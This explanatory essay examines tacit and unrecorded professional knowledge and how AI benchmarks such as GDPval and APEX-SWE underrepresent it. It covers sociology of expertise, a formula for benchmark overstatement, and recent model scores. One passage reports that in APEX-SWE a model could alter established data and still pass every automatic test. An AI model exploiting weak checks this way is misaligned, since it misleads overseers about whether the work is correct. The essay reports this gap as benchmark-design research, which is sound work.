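# Tacit professional knowledge and what AI capability benchmarks miss

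## What tacit professional knowledge is and how a test can miss it

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Doctors, lawyers and engineers gain such knowledge through practice and by working with colleagues. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare their models, and they build most of these from exams, files and other digital records. If those records leave out an important part of professional work, a benchmark score may give a false picture of what a model can do in a hospital, law firm or engineering office.

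The classic case study of such knowledge comes from physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British laboratories copied a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 (TEA) laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later people at five North American laboratories. Nobody he interviewed had made the laser work from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins twice heard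 of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

One missing detail was the length of a wire. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a capacitor about the size of a car battery, joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Members of the successful groups mounted it upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short and its inductance low. Inductance is a conductor's opposition to a sudden change in current, and it matters in a fast high-voltage pulse. A visitor could copy the frame without understanding any of this. Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes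 and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the job impossible, but another filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these methods worked.

Some of the missing knowledge may have been kept secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the work was done but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. Collins also conceded that a new, experimental field suited his argument unusually well, and that he could not rule out a laser being built from published sources alone. The study therefore shows that the papers were not enough for these builders, but not that the missing knowledge could not be written down.

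### Polanyi's thesis and Collins's three kinds

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists later called this a "paradox" and used it to explain why some jobs resist automation. Polanyi's earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains the mechanism. A person attends to a whole while relying on parts that stay in the background. A cyclist attends to riding while relying on dozens of muscular adjustments, and turning full attention to the adjustments would disrupt the ride. Similarly, in diagnosis, a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi accepted that some of the parts can be identified, for example by motion studies. But he argued that people had the skill before anyone could describe it, and that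 a learner given the description must still find the knack of putting the parts together.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided the idea by asking what stands in the way of telling.

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It is tacit "for no deep reason", Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*: perhaps someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. The engineer's short lead is an example, and Collins now files much of what the laser builders knew under this heading.
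- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. A physician who taps a patient's chest combines what the fingers feel with what the ear hears, a procedure called percussion that Polanyi used as an example of a delicate skill. Scientists might one day explain it fully, or build an instrument that does it, but the physician cannot hand it over in a sentence.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a profession. The physician Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, takes a written procedure for diagnosing a rash. It presupposes that the patient finds the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, a threshold that varies between cultures, and that the doctor can tell a rash from a bruise or a burn before choosing a procedure at all. Collins sees no way to write such judgment down completely, though he adds that this holds only as far as anyone can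 foresee.

Most work mixes all three, and they feel alike to the person doing it. Henry and colleagues filmed routine clinic visits and then questioned doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had simply not noticed at the time. This suggests that people could put into words, if questioned, much of what seems inexpressible in a consulting room, but the evidence is weak because an interview can only collect what people manage to say.

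*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether the laser example involves knowledge at all. If a laboratory copied the short lead without knowing why it mattered, it was lucky, and it is unclear that anyone there *knew* anything about the lead. This is a reasonable objection to the word "knowledge", but it weakens the practical point less, since a builder who had only the papers still ended up with a laser that did not work.

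### Four reasons why knowledge is missing from the digital record

Language models learn mainly from recorded material. Unrecorded knowledge is any knowledge absent from the digital record, and it can be absent for at least four reasons.

Tacit knowledge, such as how to perform percussion or recognise a face, may be impossible to put into words. Filming the expert does not fully solve the problem. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that learn from watching professionals, concedes that many different accounts of an expert's method will fit any finite set of observations.

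Professional knowledge often goes unstated because nobody has tried to state it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows physicists measuring how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy, a property they call Q. A Moscow team had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years, while nobody outside Moscow had got past about 5 × 10⁷. A Glasgow group exceeded 10⁸ in June 1999, during a Moscow scientist's second week in their laboratory. They had learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread, to accept a poorer vacuum in trial runs (which halved a pumping time of two and a half hours), and to keep making tiny adjustments for days where they would once have accepted a repeated reading. These lessons are easy to write down, but experimenters do not usually report details such as the vacuum of a trial run. Collins saw no sign in this case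 that the visitor had passed on anything that people cannot put into words.

Some professional knowledge is passed on only in speech. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One praised it as professionally done, but they all declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they found the style subtly wrong and the argument out of date. Collins and Thorne hold that experts acquire such judgment through conversation within closed groups, which language models do not join. Some of the information they list is available without conversation, however, such as an author's record of achievement, which anyone can look up. In software teams, when developers don't record the reasons for a design, the team relies on what *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) calls the project's "oral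 history", which an AI coding tool cannot consult.

Finally, the knowledge may sit in private files, such as patient notes, deal documents and internal incident reports. Recording a conversation tends only to add its contents to these private files. *The Digital Apprentice* warns that recordings of coaching sessions or clinical exchanges bring duties of consent, confidentiality and data protection, so most transcripts would never become public training data.

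Knowledge is tacit in the strict sense only if it cannot be put into words. In other cases, someone could write the knowledge down, or already has but restricted access to it. Writers often blur this distinction. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, thought economists used the term loosely enough to need a sceptic's guide. The difference matters because each kind of knowledge has to be captured differently. Restricted documents require permission, and spoken knowledge has to be recorded. Knowledge that nobody has tried to state requires elicitation, which means drawing knowledge or standards out of an expert. A strictly tacit skill may require examples and practice instead, and a model may still be able to learn it. An experienced lawyer may be unable to explain why a clause reads badly but still leave behind thousands of well-drafted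 clauses that a model could learn from. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) observes that current training methods already capture some tacit knowledge.

### What a benchmark score covers

An exam-style benchmark consists of self-contained questions with agreed answers, like a licensing exam. A work-sample benchmark asks for something a professional would deliver, such as a contract, a spreadsheet or a working program. Exam-style benchmarks are easy to mark, but *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats a complaint by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that these tests emphasize what language models happen to be good at, and that lawyers do not "answer bar exam questions all day".

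Work samples rarely have one right answer, so graders have to judge them against an expert standard, which is what experienced members of the profession accept as good enough. Graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria, many of them weighted. Some benchmark designers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output. When people do the grading, inter-rater agreement is how often two experts marking the same work reach the same verdict.

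Specialists in educational testing call the skill that a test claims to measure its *construct*. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test samples too little of that skill. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park, for example, might measure steering very accurately but not how the driver handles traffic. The questions themselves may still be sound. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) follows the test theorist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the conclusion people draw from a score. A medical exam score can support the conclusion that a model knows the drug interactions without supporting the conclusion that it can run a ward.

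A benchmark's choice of tasks can underrepresent professional work. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) reviews how 66 benchmarks represent the difficulties of working in an organisation, and finds tacit knowledge in only two. It finds knowledge held by colleagues in four, and contradictory sources, which a model can reconcile from the material it is given, in 25.

A test can also set a realistic task and then check too little of the result. Hua and colleagues give an example from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, in which the model must write a script that uploads a table of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original table. Three altered scripts passed all six tests, and one added check caught all three. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, the team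 found that a model could alter established data and still pass every test. This failure doesn't involve tacit knowledge, since anyone could have written down that the data should be correct.

### Two different failures

When a model scores well on a test but disappoints at work, the model may lack the necessary knowledge, or the test may be unable to show whether the model has it. People often confuse these two explanations, but simple arithmetic can distinguish them.

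Suppose that a share *w* of real work needs unrecorded knowledge, and a share *b* of the benchmark's tasks does. The coverage gap is *w* − *b*. Suppose also that the model succeeds at a rate *r* on tasks that need only recorded knowledge and at a rate *u* on the rest. The performance gap is *r* − *u*. The benchmark score is then (1 − *b*)*r* + *bu*, and success at work is (1 − *w*)*r* + *wu*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

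(*w* − *b*) × (*r* − *u*),

that is, the coverage gap times the performance gap. With invented numbers: if half of real work needs unrecorded knowledge but only a tenth of the benchmark does, and the model succeeds 80% of the time on recorded matters and 50% on the others, it scores 77% on the benchmark and 65% at work, an overstatement of 12 points.

If either gap is zero, the overstatement disappears. A benchmark with no tacit content would still correctly predict performance at work for a model that handled both sorts of task equally well. Showing that a benchmark leaves something out therefore doesn't show that models are bad at it. When *b* is zero, the score gives no information about *u*. Collins and Thorne argue from how models acquire their data that the performance gap is large at the frontier of science, but they allow that a model might arrive by chance at something like the physicists'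 criteria through patterns in the written literature. Determining whether the gap exists requires measuring *u*.

### Rival explanations

The arithmetic assumes that a model does equally well on the same kind of task in the test and at work, and that both are marked correctly. Often neither assumption holds. Hua and colleagues cite work showing that flaws in the set-up or scoring of such benchmarks can make their estimates wrong by as much as 100% in relative terms. Anyone attributing a gap between exam and practice to unrecorded professional knowledge first has to address at least five other explanations.

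1. Missing information. The model may never have received the blood test or the client's earlier letter. A specialist given the same prompt would fail too, so the obvious control is to give human experts exactly what the model got. If supplying one fact about the case cures the error, what the model lacked was that fact and not professional judgment.

2. Poor instruction-following. The task says two pages and the model writes six, or it skips the third of five questions. Those requirements were in writing. Graders can separate this explanation from the tacit one by marking stated and unstated requirements apart.

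3. File and format errors. A spreadsheet that will not open gets a low mark whatever the quality of the analysis inside it. These faults weigh heavily in work-sample benchmarks and hardly at all in multiple-choice exams, so they can produce a gap between the two by themselves. Marking the content separately from the file exposes them.

4. Memorised test items. If exam questions and their answers were in the training data, the exam score is too high and practice only looks bad by comparison. Testers call this contamination. Freshly written questions, or old ones with the details changed, give a fairer starting point.

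5. Human misuse. A patient leaves out a symptom, or a doctor ignores a correct suggestion. The result at work then belongs to a person and a model together, while the exam tested the model alone. Running the model by itself on the same cases shows how much of the loss arises between the two.

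## Arguments for and against a built-in gap between written records and expert judgment

A model could have every relevant document, follow its instructions and be graded fairly, and still fall short of an experienced professional if expert judgment depends on knowledge that written records do not supply. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued that it does, some of them decades before language models existed.

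### The case for a gap

In a 2014 paper on employment, the economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the observation that people know more than they can tell. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, uses it to explain why computers took over much clerical work but little professional work. A programmer has to specify every step, branch and exception in a conventional program. People can recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph, or make a persuasive argument, without being able to state the rules they follow, so no programmer could write those rules for a machine. Doctors choosing a cancer treatment and lawyers drafting a brief also cannot state all the rules they follow. They need to know the rules of their field, and they learn to adapt those rules to each case through years of supervised practice.

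The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a similar case against AI since the 1960s. With his brother Stuart, he developed a model in which a learner passes through five stages, from novice to expert. As Stuart Dreyfus explains in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, novices apply rules to features they can recognise without experience, "just like a computer following a program". A learner driver, for instance, may change gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, while an experienced driver changes gear at the right moment without consulting a rule. The brothers aimed this argument at expert systems, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and coding the rules they gave. If experts no longer use rules, an interviewer who insists on rules will get the ones a beginner would use.

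Research on fire commanders supports part of this account. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), describes a 1986 study by Klein and two colleagues, who expected commanders at a fire to choose between two possible plans. The commanders usually thought of only one. They pictured how it would go, changed it if they saw a flaw, and moved on to another plan only if they could not fix the first. They used familiar patterns from more than a decade of experience to judge how flames would spread or whether a house was about to collapse.

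Autor's paradox and Dreyfus's attack on expert systems both concern programs that people write rule by rule. Language models are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many internal connections, so the arguments apply to them only in part. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) considers such networks and describes an expert as someone whose neural connections have changed with the results of responding to many past situations. That description does not exclude a machine, but it implies that the machine would have to learn from situations, responses and their results. A textbook or case report preserves only the parts of these that its writer thought worth mentioning.

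Harry Collins, whose study of laser builders appeared in the previous section, approached the question through language. In 2002 Collins and Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist at Cardiff University, distinguished two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field, and *interactional expertise* is the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. A sociologist who spends years among plumbers may learn to ask good questions and answer them as a plumber would, but still be unable to install central heating. Practising plumbers who can also discuss their trade have both kinds.

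If the sociologist could pass a written test on plumbing, then passing it does not show that a candidate can plumb, which is a reason to distrust verbal exams. The problem is usually small for human candidates, because medical schools and law firms also require supervised practice, and few people learn to talk like a surgeon without spending time in an operating theatre. Examiners can therefore rely on people who talk competently about the work usually being able to do it, but this may not hold for a language model.

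The distinction matters less in some professions than in others. Fitting a pipe and drafting a contract are both contributory work, but the contract consists of words, and a model that produces a good one has done the job. Interactional expertise is also very useful by itself. Scientists often review proposals outside their specialism, and managers of large projects supervise work they could not do themselves. Collins and Evans also regard fluency in a specialist language as tacit knowledge, which people acquire by talking to specialists and cannot get from books alone. If a model has learnt from text to talk like a specialist, either text contains more of that knowledge than they thought, or the model's fluency differs from a specialist's in a way that a test could reveal.

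Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), who draw on careers in diplomacy, university administration and technology, apply the older arguments to generative AI in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*. They imagine a student who uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy. The plan is logical and well organised, but it ignores an unreliable cold chain, intermittent electricity and public distrust, and would almost certainly fail. The example is hypothetical, and each of those facts could have gone into the prompt. But it may take experience to know to ask about the electricity supply before recommending a vaccine that has to stay cold.

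The Brookings commentary *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* makes the stronger claim that AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone has put it into words. Its evidence is 668 estimates of effects from 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work. Recorded features, such as a programme's length and the state of the economy, explained about 30% of the variation in results. The commentary suggests that the unwritten skill of the people running the programmes may explain much of the rest. But it acknowledges that the unexplained variation also includes measurement error and the effects of other unrecorded features, so that variation gives no estimate of how much tacit skill matters.

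### Learning from what experts do

Experts often leave a record of their decisions even when they cannot explain them, and a model can learn from that record without an explanation. Autor now accepts this reply. The 2024 paper calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", and Autor and the computer scientist Neil Thompson say in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that it has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". They think computers now have knowledge that they cannot explain to us. They define learning only as predicting correctly what an unstated rule would lead to, and take no position on whether the machine understands the rule.

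The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed something similar in 1970 with far simpler tools, in a study that Kahneman and Klein recount. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The study used 861 patients whom other people had diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg used only the scores and the clinician's verdicts to fit a statistical formula that estimated how much weight the clinician gave each scale. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency. A person who sees the same file twice may reach different conclusions, whereas a formula applies the same weights every time.

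Goldberg's result shows that a model can recover a person's way of judging without that person explaining it, and can even improve on it. However, the clinicians and the models worked from the same 11 numbers. The clinicians could not use a patient's manner or tone of voice, so the study did not test cases where an expert relies on something absent from the file.

Autor and Thompson's example has the same limitation. They describe an older diagnostic system built on ten variables, which could never detect that an eleventh also mattered, and say that modern machine learning can find it. Modern systems can search far more varied records than Goldberg's formulas could, and researchers have even had language models infer tutors' methods from lesson transcripts. But a model can find the eleventh variable only if the data it receives contain some trace of it, perhaps in an image or a passage of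 free text.

In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported that some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell when a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not say how. By questioning them closely about particular babies, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a model that relied on published accounts of adult infection could have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A model trained on the hospital's files before this study might have learnt that a nurse's call for a doctor was a bad sign, but it would have had little chance of learning what the nurse had seen.

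The nurses' case also shows that such a gap need not be permanent, because the missing knowledge eventually became part of the written record. Later work confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme that spread widely through the profession.

### Learning from results

A model can also learn without copying experts. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the checker is reliable, nobody needs to explain how an expert would do the task, and the model may find methods that no expert uses.

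Mathematics suits this approach well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Mathematicians also rely on judgment that they find hard to explain, such as a sense of which approach is worth pursuing. Anyone who argues that unwritten judgment must keep AI out of expert work therefore has to explain why it did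 not do so in this case.

A specialist's judgment helped steer the work on the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But the checker removed any need for experts to vouch for the result.

Few professional tasks come with such a checker. Software perhaps comes closest, since developers can run a program and test it, but in the data-upload task described in the previous section, broken scripts passed all six automatic tests. A doctor may not learn for months whether a treatment was right, and patients often recover or worsen for other reasons. A contract clause may matter only if the parties have a dispute. Trial and error can teach a model what the checker measures, but in law or medicine somebody first has to decide what that should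 be. This often requires an experienced professional to judge which results count as good work.

### When expert intuition is unreliable

Failing to reproduce an expert's judgment is a serious fault only if the judgment was sound. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl cast doubt on the soundness of expert judgment in a review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians but were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl attributed part of the difference to clinicians ignoring base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among similar people.

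Later evidence is similar but less dramatic. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced clinician's overall impression adds accuracy, but weaker evidence about tacit skill in general, because the review covered tasks that were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too.

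Kahneman and Klein started from opposite sides when they tried to settle when people should trust expert intuition. Kahneman had spent years documenting errors of judgment. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure of his impressions, even when later results showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein had studied people who made good decisions under pressure. They agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition.

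- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues. There have to be stable relationships between things that someone could in principle identify and what happens next. A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, but public information about a company says little about where its share price will go, because traders have already acted on it.
- The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

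Experience without good feedback can make judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by examining the patient's tongue. Because the physician did not wash between patients, the examinations spread the disease and made the predictions come true. Confidence does not show that an intuition is good, since people can feel just as sure of a mistaken one.

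Reliability also varies within a profession. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed, and found that physicians, nurses and auditors belonged on both the good and bad lists. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at working with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. It would therefore be a mistake to treat everything a senior professional does by instinct as knowledge that AI lacks.

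These conditions weaken the general argument for a gap. Experts develop sound intuition where cues predict outcomes and feedback is good, and a model can learn from the same regularities if it receives the same cues and results. Where the conditions fail, a model's inability to reproduce the expert's hunch may be no loss. The argument is strongest where a valid cue exists and practitioners can perceive it but nobody records it, as with the babies in intensive care. Kahneman and Klein similarly say that anyone who wants to replace human judgment with a formula needs to be confident that its list of variables is adequate. They also say that genuine experts can notice when a case fits no familiar pattern and needs a fresh investigation.

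These arguments assume that good work means good outcomes, but clients and employers often apply an expert's standard instead. A senior lawyer may send back a memo for its tone or emphasis, whether or not anyone has checked that lawyer's preferences against results. A model that misses those preferences has failed by the profession's standard, even if they do nothing for the client. Researchers who report how often a model succeeds at tasks requiring unwritten judgment need to specify whether they measured success by outcomes or by expert approval.

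### How large the error could be

The two-gap formula in the previous section expresses this dispute in quantities that researchers can try to measure. A benchmark score exceeds success in practice by (*w* − *b*) × (*r* − *u*), the coverage gap times the performance gap. Here *w* is the share of practice that needs unrecorded knowledge, and *b* is the share of the benchmark that does. The model's success rate is *r* on tasks that need only recorded knowledge and *u* on tasks that need unrecorded knowledge.

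In a hypothetical profession, 40% of practice needs unrecorded knowledge, but only 5% of test items do. A model succeeds on 90% of the tasks that need only recorded knowledge and 50% of the others. It would score 88% on the benchmark (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50) but succeed on 74% of tasks in practice (0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 50). The benchmark overstates the model's performance by 14 points, which is the difference in the share of tasks needing unrecorded knowledge (0.35) times the difference in success rates (40 points).

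If the test matched practice, with 40% of its items needing unrecorded knowledge, the model would score 74% on both. If the model succeeded on 90% of both kinds of task, it would score 90% on the test and in practice, however unrepresentative the test. If it were better at the tasks needing unrecorded knowledge, the benchmark would understate its ability. For example, with 95% on those tasks and 90% on the rest, it would score 90.25% on the benchmark and 92% in practice. Autor's 2024 paper described the models of early 2024 as good at tacit knowledge and untrustworthy with facts and numbers, which would make the performance gap negative.

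A test with few items of the unrecorded kind also provides very little information about *u*. In the invented profession, raising *u* from zero to 100% would raise the benchmark score only from 85.5% to 90.5%, while success in practice would rise from 54% to 94%. Analysing these items separately would not help much, because a 200-question test would contain only ten of them, and a model that got five right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

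This can make a benchmark rank models in the wrong order, and ranking models is much of what benchmarks are for. Suppose one model succeeds on 92% of recorded-knowledge tasks and 40% of other tasks, while a rival succeeds on 88% and 70%. The first model scores higher on the benchmark (89.4% to 87.1%) but lower in practice (71.2% to 80.8%). If both models had the same performance gap, the benchmark would overstate both models' performance by the same amount and rank them correctly.

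The formula assumes that success rates within each type of task are the same in the test and in practice. Without that assumption, two more terms appear. Writing T for the test and P for practice, the full error is

(*w* − *b*)(*r*<sub>T</sub> − *u*<sub>T</sub>) + (1 − *w*)(*r*<sub>T</sub> − *r*<sub>P</sub>) + *w*(*u*<sub>T</sub> − *u*<sub>P</sub>).

The middle term covers cases in which recorded-knowledge tasks are easier in the test than at work, for instance because the model had seen the questions in training. If the model in the main example succeeded on only 80% of such tasks at work, its overall success there would fall to 68%. The benchmark would then be 20 points too high, and 6 of those points would be unrelated to unrecorded knowledge. The last term covers the same difference for tasks that call for judgment. Test items need answers that graders can agree on, so the judgment items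 may be the more clear-cut ones, and a model may do better on them than on the disputed cases that reach a consultant or a senior partner.

Dividing work into tasks that need unrecorded knowledge and tasks that don't is a simplification, because a single decision can draw on both kinds of knowledge. A decision about treatment, for example, may draw on published drug trials and on an impression of whether the patient will take the tablets. The share of work that needs unrecorded knowledge also depends on what is counted. Such tasks might be 10% of a lawyer's tasks but half of what the client is paying for.

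### Which studies can measure each gap

Researchers can measure the coverage gap without an AI model by sampling real tasks from a profession and items from a benchmark, then asking experts to classify both by the same definition. Inter-rater agreement shows whether the definition is usable. Studying the benchmark alone gives *b* but not *w*. Experts who, like the neonatal nurses, do not notice what they rely on will classify too few tasks as needing unrecorded knowledge. Observing the work or asking about particular incidents should reveal more of this knowledge than a questionnaire would.

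Measuring the performance gap requires testing a model on tasks that depend on recorded knowledge and tasks that depend on unrecorded knowledge. The tasks should be equally difficult in other respects, or a low score on the second type may only show that those tasks were harder. One way to do this is to give the model the same case twice, once with the experts' unwritten knowledge added to the prompt and once without. The improvement shows how much that knowledge helped the model, but this method cannot cover knowledge that nobody managed to put into words. Experienced professionals and beginners can attempt the same cases, and if the beginners do just as well, the cases probably did not require experience. Grading finished work can also help if experts score the unstated requirements separately from the stated ones.

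Trials and field studies measure success in practice, usually that of a person and a model together. Autor and Thompson cite one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI tool helped new customer-support staff master their work sooner. If the model works alone in the trial, comparing its success there with its benchmark score gives the whole error, but doesn't show which gap caused it, or whether either did. Even if a researcher knows the coverage gap, dividing the error by it can give the wrong value for the other gap. The division works in the main example, where 14 points divided by 0.35 is 40. In the version with questions seen in training, 20 divided by 0.35 is about 57, and the researcher would attribute to unrecorded knowledge an error that came partly from the model having already seen the questions.

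## What professional benchmarks include and leave out

The professional work a benchmark leaves out depends on which tasks its makers chose. OpenAI documented those choices in unusual detail for GDPval (named after gross domestic product), a benchmark it released in September 2025 to test AI models on samples of paid professional work.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Each sector supplied the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total pay, except retail trade, which supplied only four.

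The team used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation, to decide which occupations were digital. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled every task as digital or not. The team then weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. Lawyers, mechanical engineers, pharmacists and registered nurses all qualified, but the final list has no physicians.

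An occupation could therefore qualify for GDPval with up to 40% of its weighted tasks done away from a computer. OpenAI then excluded those tasks, accepting only ones that people perform mainly on a computer. GDPval can include a nurse's written report on a patient, but not the examination that came before it.

Working professionals wrote the tasks. OpenAI required them to have at least four years' experience, and they averaged 14. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable. It draws on something the writer had produced at work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. By its experts' estimates, the median published task takes a professional about five hours.

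Every task went through at least three human reviews. In one, a member of the same occupation confirmed that another professional could complete the task with the context provided. This makes the test fair, since a model won't fail because of a missing document. It also removes tasks that only the author could have done because they knew the client or the project's history.

GDPval prompts contain the full context of the task. In one public task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, a sound technician has to draw a one-page plan of a touring band's stage. The prompt includes details of what the band needs: the drummer needs a floor loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position and likes to hear both singers through it, the singers use earpieces but still want their voices in the loudspeakers in front of them, and the bass player has an accordion. A technician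 on tour would probably learn most of this by talking to the band. Drawing the plan still takes skill, but the task doesn't require finding out what the band needs.

### What the exclusions remove

Patwardhan and colleagues put tasks that involve "extensive tacit knowledge" outside the scope of this first version. They also excluded:

- manual and physical work
- tasks that require access to personally identifiable information
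- tasks that require proprietary software
- tasks that require communication between people.

The model also gets only one attempt at a precisely specified request. It cannot ask the client a question or revise a draft after comments.

These choices match the four reasons why knowledge goes unrecorded. They remove the most heavily tacit tasks, what colleagues tell each other, and much of what is in patient notes and client files. Knowledge that nobody had tried to state becomes an instruction once the task's author writes it into the prompt. Each choice lowers *b*, the share of test tasks that need unrecorded knowledge.

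That share is probably not zero, however. The paper does not define "extensive" or count the tasks that this rule excluded, so tasks that need a moderate amount of tacit knowledge may remain. Professionals also apply unwritten standards when they grade the work. They compare a model's deliverable with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. A lawyer can prefer one memo to another for reasons that are not in the prompt, although graders do not always agree. GDPval therefore includes some of a professional's knowledge of what a good result looks like, but leaves out much of the knowledge needed to work out what the job is.

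The professionals who assessed the tasks rated 89% as well specified, meaning about as clear as instructions at work, and gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness. But they rated only tasks that OpenAI had already accepted, so the ratings don't measure whether the collection omits typical parts of a job. Measured against O\*NET, the public set covers 26 of 41 general work activities and 25 of 35 skills, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%.

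None of this shows that models would do badly on the missing work. The paper's only direct evidence is that GPT-5 did worse when the team cut context from the prompts.

### Scores on the tasks that remain

In the first results, from September 2025, professionals compared the work of seven models with that of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the expert's or better. The graders liked its formatting and layout, and found GPT-5 stronger on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. Both faults are among the rival explanations listed in the first section, and neither has to be explained by a lack of tacit knowledge. But these losses can't be used to estimate how often such a lack would cause failure at work, because most of the heavily tacit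 tasks were excluded.

GDPval scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from 2026, reports wins or ties on 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes no GDPval results.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs a leaderboard that tests newer models on OpenAI's tasks. It compares the models with each other, not with human professionals, and converts the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Those differences are well within the margin of error, which is about 26 points for each model. The leaderboard fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so under the usual Elo formula Claude Opus 5.5 would win about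 82% of comparisons against it.

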